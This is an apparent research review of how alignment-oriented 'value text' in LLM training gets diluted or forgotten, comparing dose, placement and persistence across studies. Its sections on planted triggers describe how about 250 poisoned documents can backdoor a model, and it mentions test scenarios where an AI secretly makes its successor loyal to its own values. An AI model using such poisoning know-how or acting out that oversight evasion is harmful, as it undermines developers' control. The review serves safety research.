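# Dilution and forgetting of value text in long language-model training runs

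## Value text and the stages of a long training run

Value text is material that a developer adds to a language model's training corpus, or rewrites within it, to shape the model's behavior or preferences. Examples include a story in which an AI system turns down a chance to deceive its operators and a violent web page rewritten as a history lesson. Developers have usually done this shaping at the end of training, when the model learns to act as an assistant, but some researchers now do part of it in the much longer stages before that. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes one version of this as an increasingly active line of research, with mixed evidence on how well the effects persist through later training.

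The supply of value text is limited, because someone must write it or pay for a model to generate it and for people to check it, while a training run may cover trillions of words. A developer therefore has to decide how much value text to use and when in the run to use it, knowing that training will usually continue afterwards and may undo the effect.

### How a model learns from text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most of its training is next-token prediction. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The training program averages this loss over a large group of documents, the batch, and works out how a small change to each of the model's parameters would alter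 it. It then moves all the parameters at once in the direction that lowers the loss. That move is a gradient step, and in its simplest form it is

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets how far one batch can move the model. Optimisers in common use, such as AdamW, rescale the gradient and also shrink the parameters slightly at every step (weight decay).

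This procedure treats value text like any other text. It averages a story about an honest AI system into the batch just as it would a recipe, and the next step, on other documents, changes the same parameters again. The batches are also very large. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that Soofi S, a German-English model, trained on about 25 million tokens per gradient step and took 794,728 steps to get through the first 20 trillion tokens. A thousand-token story would make up one part in 25,000 of the tokens in a single step.

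The learning rate follows a schedule. It climbs from near zero during a short warm-up, stays high for a long time and then falls. In the Soofi S run, it rose to 0.001 within 254 steps, stayed there for the 20 trillion tokens, and dropped a hundredfold over the next 5 trillion. Other developers lower the rate more gradually. For the 7-billion-parameter model in Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), *Olmo 3*, it declined along a smooth curve to a tenth of its peak. Under both schedules, a document's position in the run determines how large the updates are when the model trains on it.

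### From pretraining to post-training

Companies with the strongest proprietary models do not publish their schedules in detail, so the best view comes from open projects. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, give the data and the peak learning rate for each main stage of a 16-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | Data | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
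| Midtraining | about 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension, first part | about 194 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension, second part | about 20 billion tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.9 million examples | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Preference training | 150,000 pairs of answers | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,800 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict general text such as web pages, code, mathematics, and scientific writing. Here it accounts for about 96% of all tokens before post-training.

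Midtraining follows pretraining and uses a smaller, more selective corpus. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that trains on specialised data mixed with some general text. This phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Developers often raise the learning rate for midtraining because pretraining ends at a low rate. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), the model needs a higher rate to learn the new data, but too high a rate damages general abilities even when some of the old data stays in the mix. In the Instella-MoE run, the rate had fallen to 4 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of pretraining, and midtraining started from a peak five times higher.

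Annealing is the final part of a stage, in which the learning rate falls towards zero. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that developers commonly put their best data there. This lets them get more out of scarce data, because the loss drops much faster while the learning rate is falling than during the rest of training (*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, 2026).

Researchers use "mid-training" and "annealing" loosely, which matters when comparing experiments. *ReMiT* (2026) treats them as names for one phase. In the Soofi S run, the main annealing took 5 trillion tokens, nearly as many as all of Olmo 3's pretraining. A model may therefore train on "late" value text while the learning rate is falling in one study and just after it has been raised in another.

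Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a model whose base training is already complete. It can be large and have several stages of its own. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports stages of about 974 billion tokens of broad English and Indic text, 195 billion tokens of annealing, and 100 billion tokens of long documents. A developer who starts from someone else's base model cannot change the original corpus, so continued pretraining is their first chance to add value text.

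These stages produce the base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Post-training uses very little data compared with pretraining, but it directly affects how the assistant behaves, and its weight updates are not always small. Instella-MoE's fine-tuning, for example, began at a higher learning rate than its pretraining ended with.

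### What value text looks like

The most literal kind of value text is documents about AI systems behaving well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had language models write millions of them as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film plot summaries. Each document shows an AI system taking the acceptable action in a high-stakes situation and explains why the system avoided the alternative.

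A different approach is to rewrite the harmful pages already in a web corpus. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a model to do this, keeping the facts and explaining what is wrong or dangerous about the content. One original page was a bare catalogue entry for a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynching was and how racism lay behind it. The rewritten pages total about 100 billion tokens.

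Maini and colleagues also used the worst pages to make refusal dialogues, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines, gives a reason and, where possible, offers an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations so that refusals would not be tied to one format. For another set, they rewrote the dialogues as essays with a moral lesson.

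Some value text ties a particular value to the AI's identity. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) generated reports and policy papers on the premise that an AI that has learned to help people, avoid harm and tell the truth will come to feel for other creatures too. Their template picked at random from lists of 50 institutions and 40 subject areas, and repeated key phrases across the documents. The documents present concern for animal welfare as normal practice at competent institutions, without ever instructing the reader to care about animals.

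Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, kept the original documents and inserted first-person comments averaging 53 tokens into about a tenth of them. In each comment, an imagined assistant responds to what it has just read in light of a written constitution.

These differences make it hard to compare amounts of value text, because a token of one kind may not have the same effect as a token of another. The 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages replace material the developer would otherwise have had to keep or delete, and their supply depends on how much harmful text the corpus originally held. Minder and colleagues' comments total 2.7 billion tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents total about 5 million, and the model was trained on them after it had finished pretraining.

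### Measuring the effect

The misalignment rate, one of the two measures researchers mostly use, is the percentage of test scenarios in which a model picks the action that the test's designers class as misaligned. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 such scenarios, each with two possible actions, and made the misaligned one tempting by having it serve many different goals. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, without evaluators noticing, to the model's own values. The researchers averaged results over eight versions of the prompt, including both orders of the answers, so that wording and order would not decide the outcome.

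A model that chose at random would score 50% on this test, so a rate in the forties is weak evidence of a leaning in either direction. Tice and colleagues also concede that single-turn choices measure propensities, not whether a model carries out misaligned acts. A model can pick the right option on the test and still behave badly over a long task with real tools.

The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests with which a model complies, often after someone has disguised the request or added text designed to overcome a refusal. Maini and colleagues report a fall from 38.8% to 8.4% for their whole package, which also included filtering and warning tags, so the fall cannot be attributed to the rewritten pages alone. Rates from different papers are also hard to compare. For most of their attacks, Minder and colleagues count a success if any one of five sampled answers complies,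 which is a much stricter test of the model than judging a single answer.

Minder and colleagues found that comments added only near the end of pretraining lowered the attack success rate but did not improve performance on two-option dilemmas. Resistance to harmful requests is therefore not a reliable proxy for what a model prefers when nobody is attacking it.

Researchers must also test base models and post-trained models separately. A base model continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Maini and colleagues therefore wrote completion-style tests, which supply the opening of a harmful passage and check whether the model continues it. Post-trained models get ordinary requests instead, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Post-training also usually adds its own safety examples, and a low rate of harmful responses afterward may be entirely due to them. Researchers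 can rule this out only by comparing the model with a control that had identical post-training but no value text.

The ranking of models can reverse between tests done before and after post-training. In Tice and colleagues' experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems scored worse than the control before post-training, but better than the control after both had the same post-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also test models after fine-tuning them on harmless mathematics problems, since such training can unintentionally weaken refusals.

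### Amount, placement and persistence

A developer needs to know how much value text a run requires, and whether the absolute number of documents or their share of the corpus matters. The developer also needs to know whether it matters where in the schedule the text goes, and how much of the effect survives further training without value text. On the last question, Brazilek and Tidmarsh raise the concern that values might "wash out". Skills can be lost this way, but values may behave differently. Liu and colleagues trained Instella-MoE on 194 billion tokens that combined long documents with midtraining-quality text, which was included to limit forgetting. The model's score on a test of school mathematics still fell from 77.1 to 62.8, and restoring it took a further 20 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code.

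Experiments easily mix these questions up. Suppose a developer has one billion tokens of value text and uses the Instella-MoE schedule. The text's share of all tokens in the run is about 0.013% wherever it is placed. If it were spread evenly through pretraining, each 16.8-million-token batch would contain about 2,400 tokens of it. If it were confined to midtraining, each 4.2-million-token batch would contain about 42,000, a local share of 1%. The model would also train on it at a different learning rate, and the average value document would be followed by about 260 billion tokens of further base training, compared with about 3.9 trillion if the text were spread through pretraining.

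If the late version scored better, the developer would not know why. Late text might teach more, the density of the value text might matter, or the model might have had less time to forget. If the cause was less forgetting, the advantage might disappear with further training.

Existing experiments remove some of these confounds but not others. Sam and colleagues started their interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run, so a later start also meant less safety text. Minder and colleagues avoided this by training their early and late models on the same comments, but the late model had still seen them more recently when post-training began. Testing both models after the same amount of further training since they last saw the comments would equalize forgetting, but the early model would then have trained on far less other text.

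## Dilution: share of the corpus or number of documents

Dilution means that a fixed amount of value text has less effect when the model trains on more of other kinds of text. How much dilution to expect depends on how researchers measure that amount. They can state it in several ways, including as a share of the corpus or as a number of documents, and a fixed number of documents becomes a smaller share as the corpus grows.

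### Ways to state an amount

The count is the absolute number of value-text documents the model trains on, or of tokens in them, whatever the size of the corpus. It combines the number of distinct documents with the number of repetitions, meaning how often the model trains on each one. The share is value-text tokens divided by all tokens in the whole run, and the local share is the same ratio within one stage:

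V = D × R × ℓ

share = V / T

local share in stage k = V_k / T_k

Here V is the count in tokens, D the number of distinct documents, R the average number of repetitions, ℓ the average document length and T the number of tokens in the run.

Tice and colleagues trained versions of their model in which the amount of value text and its share of a training stage vary separately. One version received 500 million tokens of value text during a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens. Another received the same 500 million tokens during a continued pretraining stage of only 1 billion. Value text made up about 0.09% of the whole run in both cases, but 1% of the stage in the first and 50% in the second. A third version received 5 billion tokens of value text in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, which raised the total elevenfold while keeping the share of each stage near 1%.

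Tice and colleagues' documents average about 740 tokens, so a developer could reach 500 million tokens with roughly 680,000 distinct documents, or with 6,800 documents each shown a hundred times. The number of distinct documents can also mislead, because many of them may teach the same lesson. Tice and colleagues generated an average of 2,815 documents about aligned behavior for each of 2,671 test scenarios, so a model can encounter the same lesson thousands of times without seeing any document twice. Researchers who study factual memory call each encounter an exposure.

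The arithmetic becomes uncomfortable at the scale of current runs:

| Corpus | Share made up by 500 million tokens | Tokens needed for 1% | Documents needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion tokens (one midtraining stage) | 1% | 500 million | 0.7 million |
| 550 billion tokens (pretraining plus midtraining) | 0.09% | 5.5 billion | 7.4 million |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.003% | 150 billion | about 200 million |

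Soofi S trained on 25 trillion tokens, so fifteen trillion is not an extreme figure. Holding value text at 1% of such a run would take nearly fourteen times as many documents as Tice and colleagues generated for all their experiments. This could be done, since Maini and colleagues produced 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages, but it would be a large project in its own right.

### What each hypothesis predicts

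If the effect depends on the documents' share of the corpus, a developer who moves from 550 billion to 15 trillion tokens and keeps the same documents cuts that share 27-fold and should expect a correspondingly smaller effect. If it depends on the number of documents, the same documents should work as well in the larger run. More generally, the number of documents needed for a given effect might grow as T^b, where T is the number of training tokens. The pure count hypothesis is b = 0, the pure share hypothesis is b = 1, and intermediate values are possible.

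To tell whether the share of the corpus or the number of documents matters, an experimenter has to vary corpus size and document count separately. Raising the share within a corpus of fixed size also raises the count, so it cannot show which one is responsible. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) faced this limit in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, though they were asking a different question. They corrupted a fraction ε of a model's training tokens and compared it with a clean model of the same size and token budget. The relative rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on clean text roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a. The law uses the share, but the number of corrupted tokens rose in proportion to ε. For a single model, C and a also drifted during training, so the share alone did not determine the damage.

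### Planted triggers

The best evidence that the number of documents matters, rather than their share of the corpus, comes from computer security. A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. Earlier work on planting backdoors in pretraining had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make the attack harder as corpora grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by pretraining 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora of 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through each corpus to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

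It took more than 100 documents to succeed at any model size, and 250 were enough at all of them. Those 250 documents hold about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model's corpus contained, on average, one of them per billion tokens.

These results do not refute the share hypothesis by themselves, because the models grew along with their corpora and larger models can learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. By their figures, 100 documents make up about 0.0028% of the 6-billion-token corpus, and 250 documents make up about 0.0018% of the 24-billion-token corpus. The model is the same size in both cases, and it learned the trigger from the smaller share. This is hard to reconcile with any rule based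 on share alone, although the corpus varied only fourfold at a fixed model size.

In a second set of experiments, which covered a wider range of shares, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At shares from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many examples of the switch the model had seen so far. In fine-tuning, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

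The model did need more examples when they filled a large part of each batch that contained them. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning takes a certain number of successive gradient steps on the material, so packing many examples into one step wastes some of them. In their tests, the examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of those batches. Most value text is far sparser, but the continued-pretraining stage in which half the tokens were value text falls within that range.

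A backdoor can also fade after it is installed. Once the language switch worked nearly every time, Souly and colleagues trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the examples. The mixing methods had no simple ranking, since one model lost the behavior sooner than another but retained more of it after 3,000 steps. A number of documents that is enough while they still appear in training may therefore not be enough when a long stretch of other training follows.

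### Facts mixed with other text

Small doses look less effective in studies of factual memory. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of information from them a model stored per parameter. Models trained only on these biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and about 1 bit after 100. They then kept the useful biographies at 100 exposures and added seven tokens of junk for every useful token. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, far too many for the model to learn. Storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20.

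That is dilution in its plainest form, with the count unchanged and the effect almost gone. But share does not explain the rest of what they found. Useful text stayed at one-eighth of the tokens while the results changed a great deal:

- With 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures, the loss relative to 100 exposures without junk shrank to factors of 3, 1.5 and 1.3.
- With junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, the useful facts suffered no loss at all.
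- With a special token at the start of every useful document, the loss at 100 exposures was a factor of 2 instead of 20.

Seven-eighths of the corpus could therefore be very harmful or harmless, depending on what that portion contained and whether the model could distinguish the useful text from the rest.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that recall need not decline gradually as a text's share of the corpus shrinks. They mixed synthetic biographies with educational web pages. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. The pattern recurred in models with up to 6.9 billion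 parameters.

Longer training did not help below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended training to 512 billion tokens at a mixing ratio of 20%, but the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. This result is inconsistent with the count hypothesis.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and that training allocates it wherever it reduces the average loss most. A fact that rarely comes up saves little loss, so storing it is not worth the room until its frequency passes a threshold. In their theory, the threshold frequency f falls as the model's capacity M grows:

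f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The exponent α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls with model size. Gu and colleagues measured a total exponent of about 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger would learn facts about fourteen times rarer.

This law may partly reconcile the two bodies of evidence. The count a fact needs is proportional to f × T. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, as it did across Souly and colleagues' standard runs, the required count changes as M^(−0.15), which is nearly flat, so a rule about frequency would look like a rule about count. Applying a law about facts to triggers is an inference, and the runs with halved and doubled corpora suggest that it is not the full explanation. Still, the law suggests that dilution is most likely when the corpus grows and the model does not. Many developers now train this way.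 Instella-MoE, for example, was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, or about 440 per parameter, compared with 20 in Souly and colleagues' standard runs.

Because of the threshold, a model can also learn more when its training text covers fewer facts. When Gu and colleagues continued training the 410-million-parameter model on real Wikipedia biographies at a mixing ratio of 10%, randomly discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned, because each remaining fact came up more often. A developer with little value text might similarly do better to teach fewer lessons more often. Each lesson can still be worded in many ways, since every document that teaches it counts as an exposure.

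All these results concern large sets of unrelated facts, each of which takes up separate capacity in the model. A value may need less capacity, because one general tendency to tell operators the truth could cover thousands of situations. No one has measured how much capacity such a tendency needs.

### From triggers to values

If 250 documents can plant a trigger in corpora of very different sizes, a fixed set of value documents might also keep its effect as the corpus grows. Tice and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' result and list this possibility as an open question. The inference assumes that the behavior belongs to a rare context, that no other text teaches something different in that context, and that the behavior is simple enough for a few hundred examples to specify.

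The loss function shows why the first two carry so much weight. Next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose that in some context the corpus continues as the value text teaches N_v times, and in a conflicting way N_o times. A model that matched frequencies exactly would give the taught continuation the probability

P = N_v / (N_v + N_o)

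For a trigger, N_o is zero, so P equals 1 however large the corpus is, and learning the association depends only on whether the model sees enough examples. For a value expressed in ordinary contexts, N_o usually grows with the corpus while N_v stays fixed, so P falls. The relevant share in this case is the value text's share of texts about the same situation, which may be much higher or lower than its share of the whole corpus.

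Real models depart from this formula. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses it as a baseline, under which a frequency-matching model scores exactly 0.5 if every problem occurs once with a correct answer and once with a corrupted one. According to the paper, models trained on contradictory text nevertheless tend to prefer the correct answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that models learn faster from formal, correctly spelled text and favour it when sources conflict, apparently because text with these features tends to agree with most of the data. Value text written in a formal style could therefore have more influence than its quantity suggests. However, many value questions have no correct answer that the rest of the corpus independently supports.

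The premise that the context is rare fails for values that people express in everyday writing. For example, people constantly take political positions on taxes or immigration in news, forums and essays. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stance of training data on policy issues with the stance of models trained on it. For the base version of Olmo 3, the correlation between the model's stance and that of its midtraining data was 0.91. This correlation cannot show which text caused the stance, but it is what one would expect if the model followed the balance of a large body of writing. A few hundred documents would be unlikely to shift that balance.

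The premise that the corpus contains **no contradicting text** can fail even when the exact situation is rare. Few documents describe an AI system designing its own successor, but a great many describe AI systems that turn on their makers. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models learn facts that fit a general pattern faster than exceptions to it, and a loyal AI system may be such an exception. Tice and colleagues' filter for text about AI, which also caught hostile non-human characters, flagged 9.3% of their pretraining corpus, or about 46 billion tokens. Much of that text is probably neutral, but replacing it with other web pages lowered the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 31%, so some of it evidently made the model more misaligned. Alongside the flagged text, their 5 billion tokens of value text made up about a tenth of the text about AI. In a 15-trillion-token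 corpus with the same proportions, the flagged text would come to about 1.4 trillion tokens.

Honesty is harder to specify than producing gibberish or changing language, because it requires different words in a laboratory report, a sales conversation and a message to a grieving friend. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result that is weak evidence that they do. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a universal backdoor through preference training, but failed when they corrupted less than about 5% of the data. The comparison is loose because the training stage differed as well as the behavior.

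Some values satisfy all three premises reasonably well. For example, a developer might want a model to report suspected data leaks through a procedure with a newly invented name. No other text mentions the procedure, and the required response is nearly the same each time. Souly and colleagues' result is most likely to apply to rules like this, though few people would call them central to a model's character.

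### The cost of making value text distinctive

A developer could try to restore the missing premises by giving value text a distinctive mark, such as a source tag. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with a special token suggest that this would reduce dilution, but Clarke and colleagues' experiments suggest that it might also have drawbacks.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples that carried a trigger and a hidden trace of a habit, answering in German. The model did not pick up the habit. When they added 100,000 similar examples with neither the trigger nor the habit, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. Adding other text had strengthened the effect. Their explanation is that, without contrasting examples, the model cannot tell whether the habit goes with the trigger or with the task in general.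 In a simple regression model of this process, the strength of the habit is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p is the number of examples with the habit, n_c the number of contrasting ones, q the similarity between the two sets, and a and c constants. As n_c grows without limit, L approaches 1 / (1 + c/n_p). The share drops out, and only the count remains.

The protection depended on the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger from the examples, the habit disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They also cite an experiment on the same kind of hidden transfer, in which Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated the trait by drawing a quarter of the data from a neutral source. Both are fine-tuning studies, and Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, so the results may differ in pretraining.

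If value text behaves the same way, a mark that protects it from dilution will also tend to confine the value to inputs that carry the mark. The mark could be accidental. For example, a model could learn to associate concern for animals with the stock phrases in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents. A test that reuses those phrases could then show a strong effect even when the documents are a very small share of the corpus, while the model's answers to ordinary users stay the same.

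## How much value text experiments have needed

A developer deciding how much value text to use would want a dose-response curve, which plots a measure such as the misalignment rate against the number of value-text tokens. To produce one, an experimenter has to train several models that differ only in that number, including one trained without value text. Every dose must use the same kind of documents in the same part of the training schedule. Each dose also needs repeated runs with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting parameters and the order of its data, because two runs on the same text produce slightly different models. The experimenter has to test the models both before and after post-training.

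No experiment on value text published by October 2026 appears to meet all of these conditions. The largest experiment tested a single dose. The studies that tested several doses used small models, unusual values, or toxic text rather than text meant to improve values.

### One dose of documents about AI systems

In their main experiment, Tice and colleagues included 5.5 billion tokens of documents about AI systems that behave well in one model's training data, with 500 million of those tokens in midtraining. The documents made up about 1% of each training stage. A second model received the same amount of text about AI systems that misbehave, and a third received ordinary web pages in place of the text about AI.

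The test scenarios form two sets. The first came from essays, company blogs and podcast transcripts on AI safety, and the added documents were based on its situations. The second contains 1,503 scenarios from a textbook, and none of the added documents matched them.

| Base model | Misalignment rate, first set | Misalignment rate, textbook set |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
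| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |
| Text about AI removed, aligned documents added | 4% | 4% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, and much of it remained after post-training. With no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), the post-trained control model picked the misaligned action 35% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained with the aligned documents.

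These figures show that 5.5 billion tokens are enough in this setting, but not how many are necessary. Many curves fit the two points, 45% at zero tokens and 9% at 5.5 billion. If the rate fell in a straight line, a tenth of the tokens would leave it at about 41%, but if it dropped steeply and then flattened, a tenth might already bring it to 9%. Tice and colleagues also trained a model with only the 500 million midtraining tokens, and it scored 6%, but that model differed in the placement of the tokens as well as the amount.

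The results with misaligned documents are a reason not to assume that the effect grows smoothly with the amount of text. At 5.5 billion tokens, these documents raised the rate by only 6 points on the first set and not at all on the second. The rate had plenty of room to rise, since the same kind of documents in midtraining alone, at a tenth of the amount, took it to 67%. The small effect therefore can't be explained by the web already containing so much about hostile machines that more adds little. The model that had trained on misaligned documents from the start also became substantially less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of those documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no explanation.

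They also did not repeat any run with another seed. Their error bars of one or two points measure variation across the eight wordings of the prompt, not between training runs. The choice of seed could explain a difference of 6 points but is unlikely to explain one of 36.

The only hint about the effect of smaller amounts of value text comes from tests that Tice and colleagues ran every 2,000 steps during midtraining. The models typically reached their final misalignment rates fairly early in the stage, which suggests that less value text would have been enough. By the first test, a model had trained on about 8.4 billion midtraining tokens, of which roughly 84 million were value text.

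This is weaker evidence than a run with less value text would provide. Training on value text continued after the rates had settled, and may have kept them there. The learning rate was also still high at that point, so an early test does not show where a run with less value text would have ended up. Midtraining was also the stage in which the models first trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, the format of the test, so some of the early change in the rates may come from learning to answer such questions at all.

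Cost explains much of the gap. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one complete run, including post-training, at about $35,000, and the cost of generating a billion tokens of documents at about $500. Training on six doses with three seeds each would cost $630,000, while the documents would cost a few thousand dollars. Starting every run from the same pretrained model and varying only midtraining would reduce the total to roughly a tenth. That would be a good use of a modest grant, although the resulting dose-response curve would hold only for value text added late in training.

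More value text may also reduce general ability. The model that received aligned documents throughout training averaged 45% on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning after post-training, against 49% for the control. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, it scored 55%, against 66% for the control. Adding the documents also changed the order of the training data, and the runs were not repeated with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to the documents.

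### Removing text about AI

Filtering reduces the amount of text that may teach something contrary to the value text. Tice and colleagues filtered with a list of words rather than a trained classifier. They removed any document that mentioned, for example, HAL 9000 or large language models, and any in which a word such as "robot" appeared together with one such as "dangerous" or "manipulates". They tuned the list on 529 hand-labelled documents, aiming to catch all 230 that showed hostile AI systems or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. The final list stayed within that limit in both pretraining and midtraining.

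Such a filter catches a lot of harmless text. This one removed a news report on a public meeting about military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. To keep the corpus at its original size, Tice and colleagues repeated pages that had passed the filter, so the filtered model was trained on about 454 billion distinct tokens instead of 500 billion.

Removing roughly 50 billion tokens lowered the misalignment rate on the first set by 14 points. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents lowered it by 36 points, over twenty times as much per token. This comparison overstates the advantage of adding documents, since much of what the filter removed had no bearing on how an AI system should behave, but it is enough for a developer to choose adding over filtering. On a personality questionnaire, the filtered base model also scored worse than the control on traits such as narcissism, and its answers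 were closer to random choice. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had a poor understanding of how an AI system is supposed to act.

The last row of the table is relevant to dilution by contrary text. With the same aligned documents, the rate was 4% in the filtered corpus and 9% in the unfiltered one. We would expect a difference in this direction if aligned and misaligned portrayals compete, but it is small and largely vanished after post-training. So at a dose of 1%, the natural text about AI did little to weaken the documents' effect. It might weaken the effect of a much smaller dose more.

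### The same number of tokens, different results

Tice and colleagues also tried two sets of stories, making up 1% to 2% of midtraining. The first was 5,219 works of public-domain fiction (881 million tokens), rewritten to include a good AI character. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The second had 28,872 stories (346 million tokens) about a virtuous being with an invented name, whose conduct followed a list of constitutional principles.

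Both did far worse than the documents written around high-stakes scenarios, even though the rewritten fiction contained more tokens than the scenario documents' 500 million. Tice and colleagues offer two reasons. Most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, while the scenario documents discuss AI behavior in almost every line. The stories were also set in low-stakes situations, and a model of this size may be unable to apply what it learned from them to a choice about its own shutdown.

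A third difference is the number of documents. The rewritten books averaged about 170,000 tokens each, so the model trained on about 5,000 of them, compared with roughly 680,000 scenario documents. If a model learns a value from separate encounters with it, as it seems to learn facts, a long novel may teach the value little better than a short article does.

The most obvious explanation for the scenario documents' success is that they resembled the test. Each question in the first set had thousands of documents written around it, so the drop to 9% on those questions could be almost entirely recall.

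The textbook questions are the main evidence against this objection, and they rule out its simplest version, since the rate fell just as steeply on them. But they closely resemble the first set. The same language model wrote both sets in the same two-option format, and both concern deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight. The results therefore show that a model can transfer what it learned from one collection of AI-safety dilemmas to another. The documents made almost no difference on a questionnaire about general personality traits such as openness and agreeableness, and Tice and colleagues describe the effect as probably fairly narrow. The 5.5 billion tokens taught the model a particular habit of choice, and teaching a broader value might require more text or different text.

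*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tests the effect of resemblance while holding the number of tokens fixed. In its main experiment, a model assigns ships to trade routes under an invented charter of seven clauses. The researchers trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, fine-tuned them on examples demonstrating five of the clauses, and tested them on the other two.

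Without the charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the two undemonstrated clauses 19% of the time. With them, it did so 53% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 26% and 37%. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed someone applying those two clauses with the same number of tokens describing the clauses in general terms, so demonstrations were more effective per token than descriptions. This is a problem for teaching by principle, because the situations that matter most are the ones for which nobody has written a demonstration.

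### Adding one kind of text after another

Maini and colleagues come closer to testing a series of doses. They trained several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding more safety text to the corpus each time, and scored every web page for harmfulness from 0 to 5. All versions went through the same post-training, which included safety examples, and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics. The attack success rates below were measured after this fine-tuning.

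| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with score 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages from scores 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues made from scores 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral-education essays | 20.0% |

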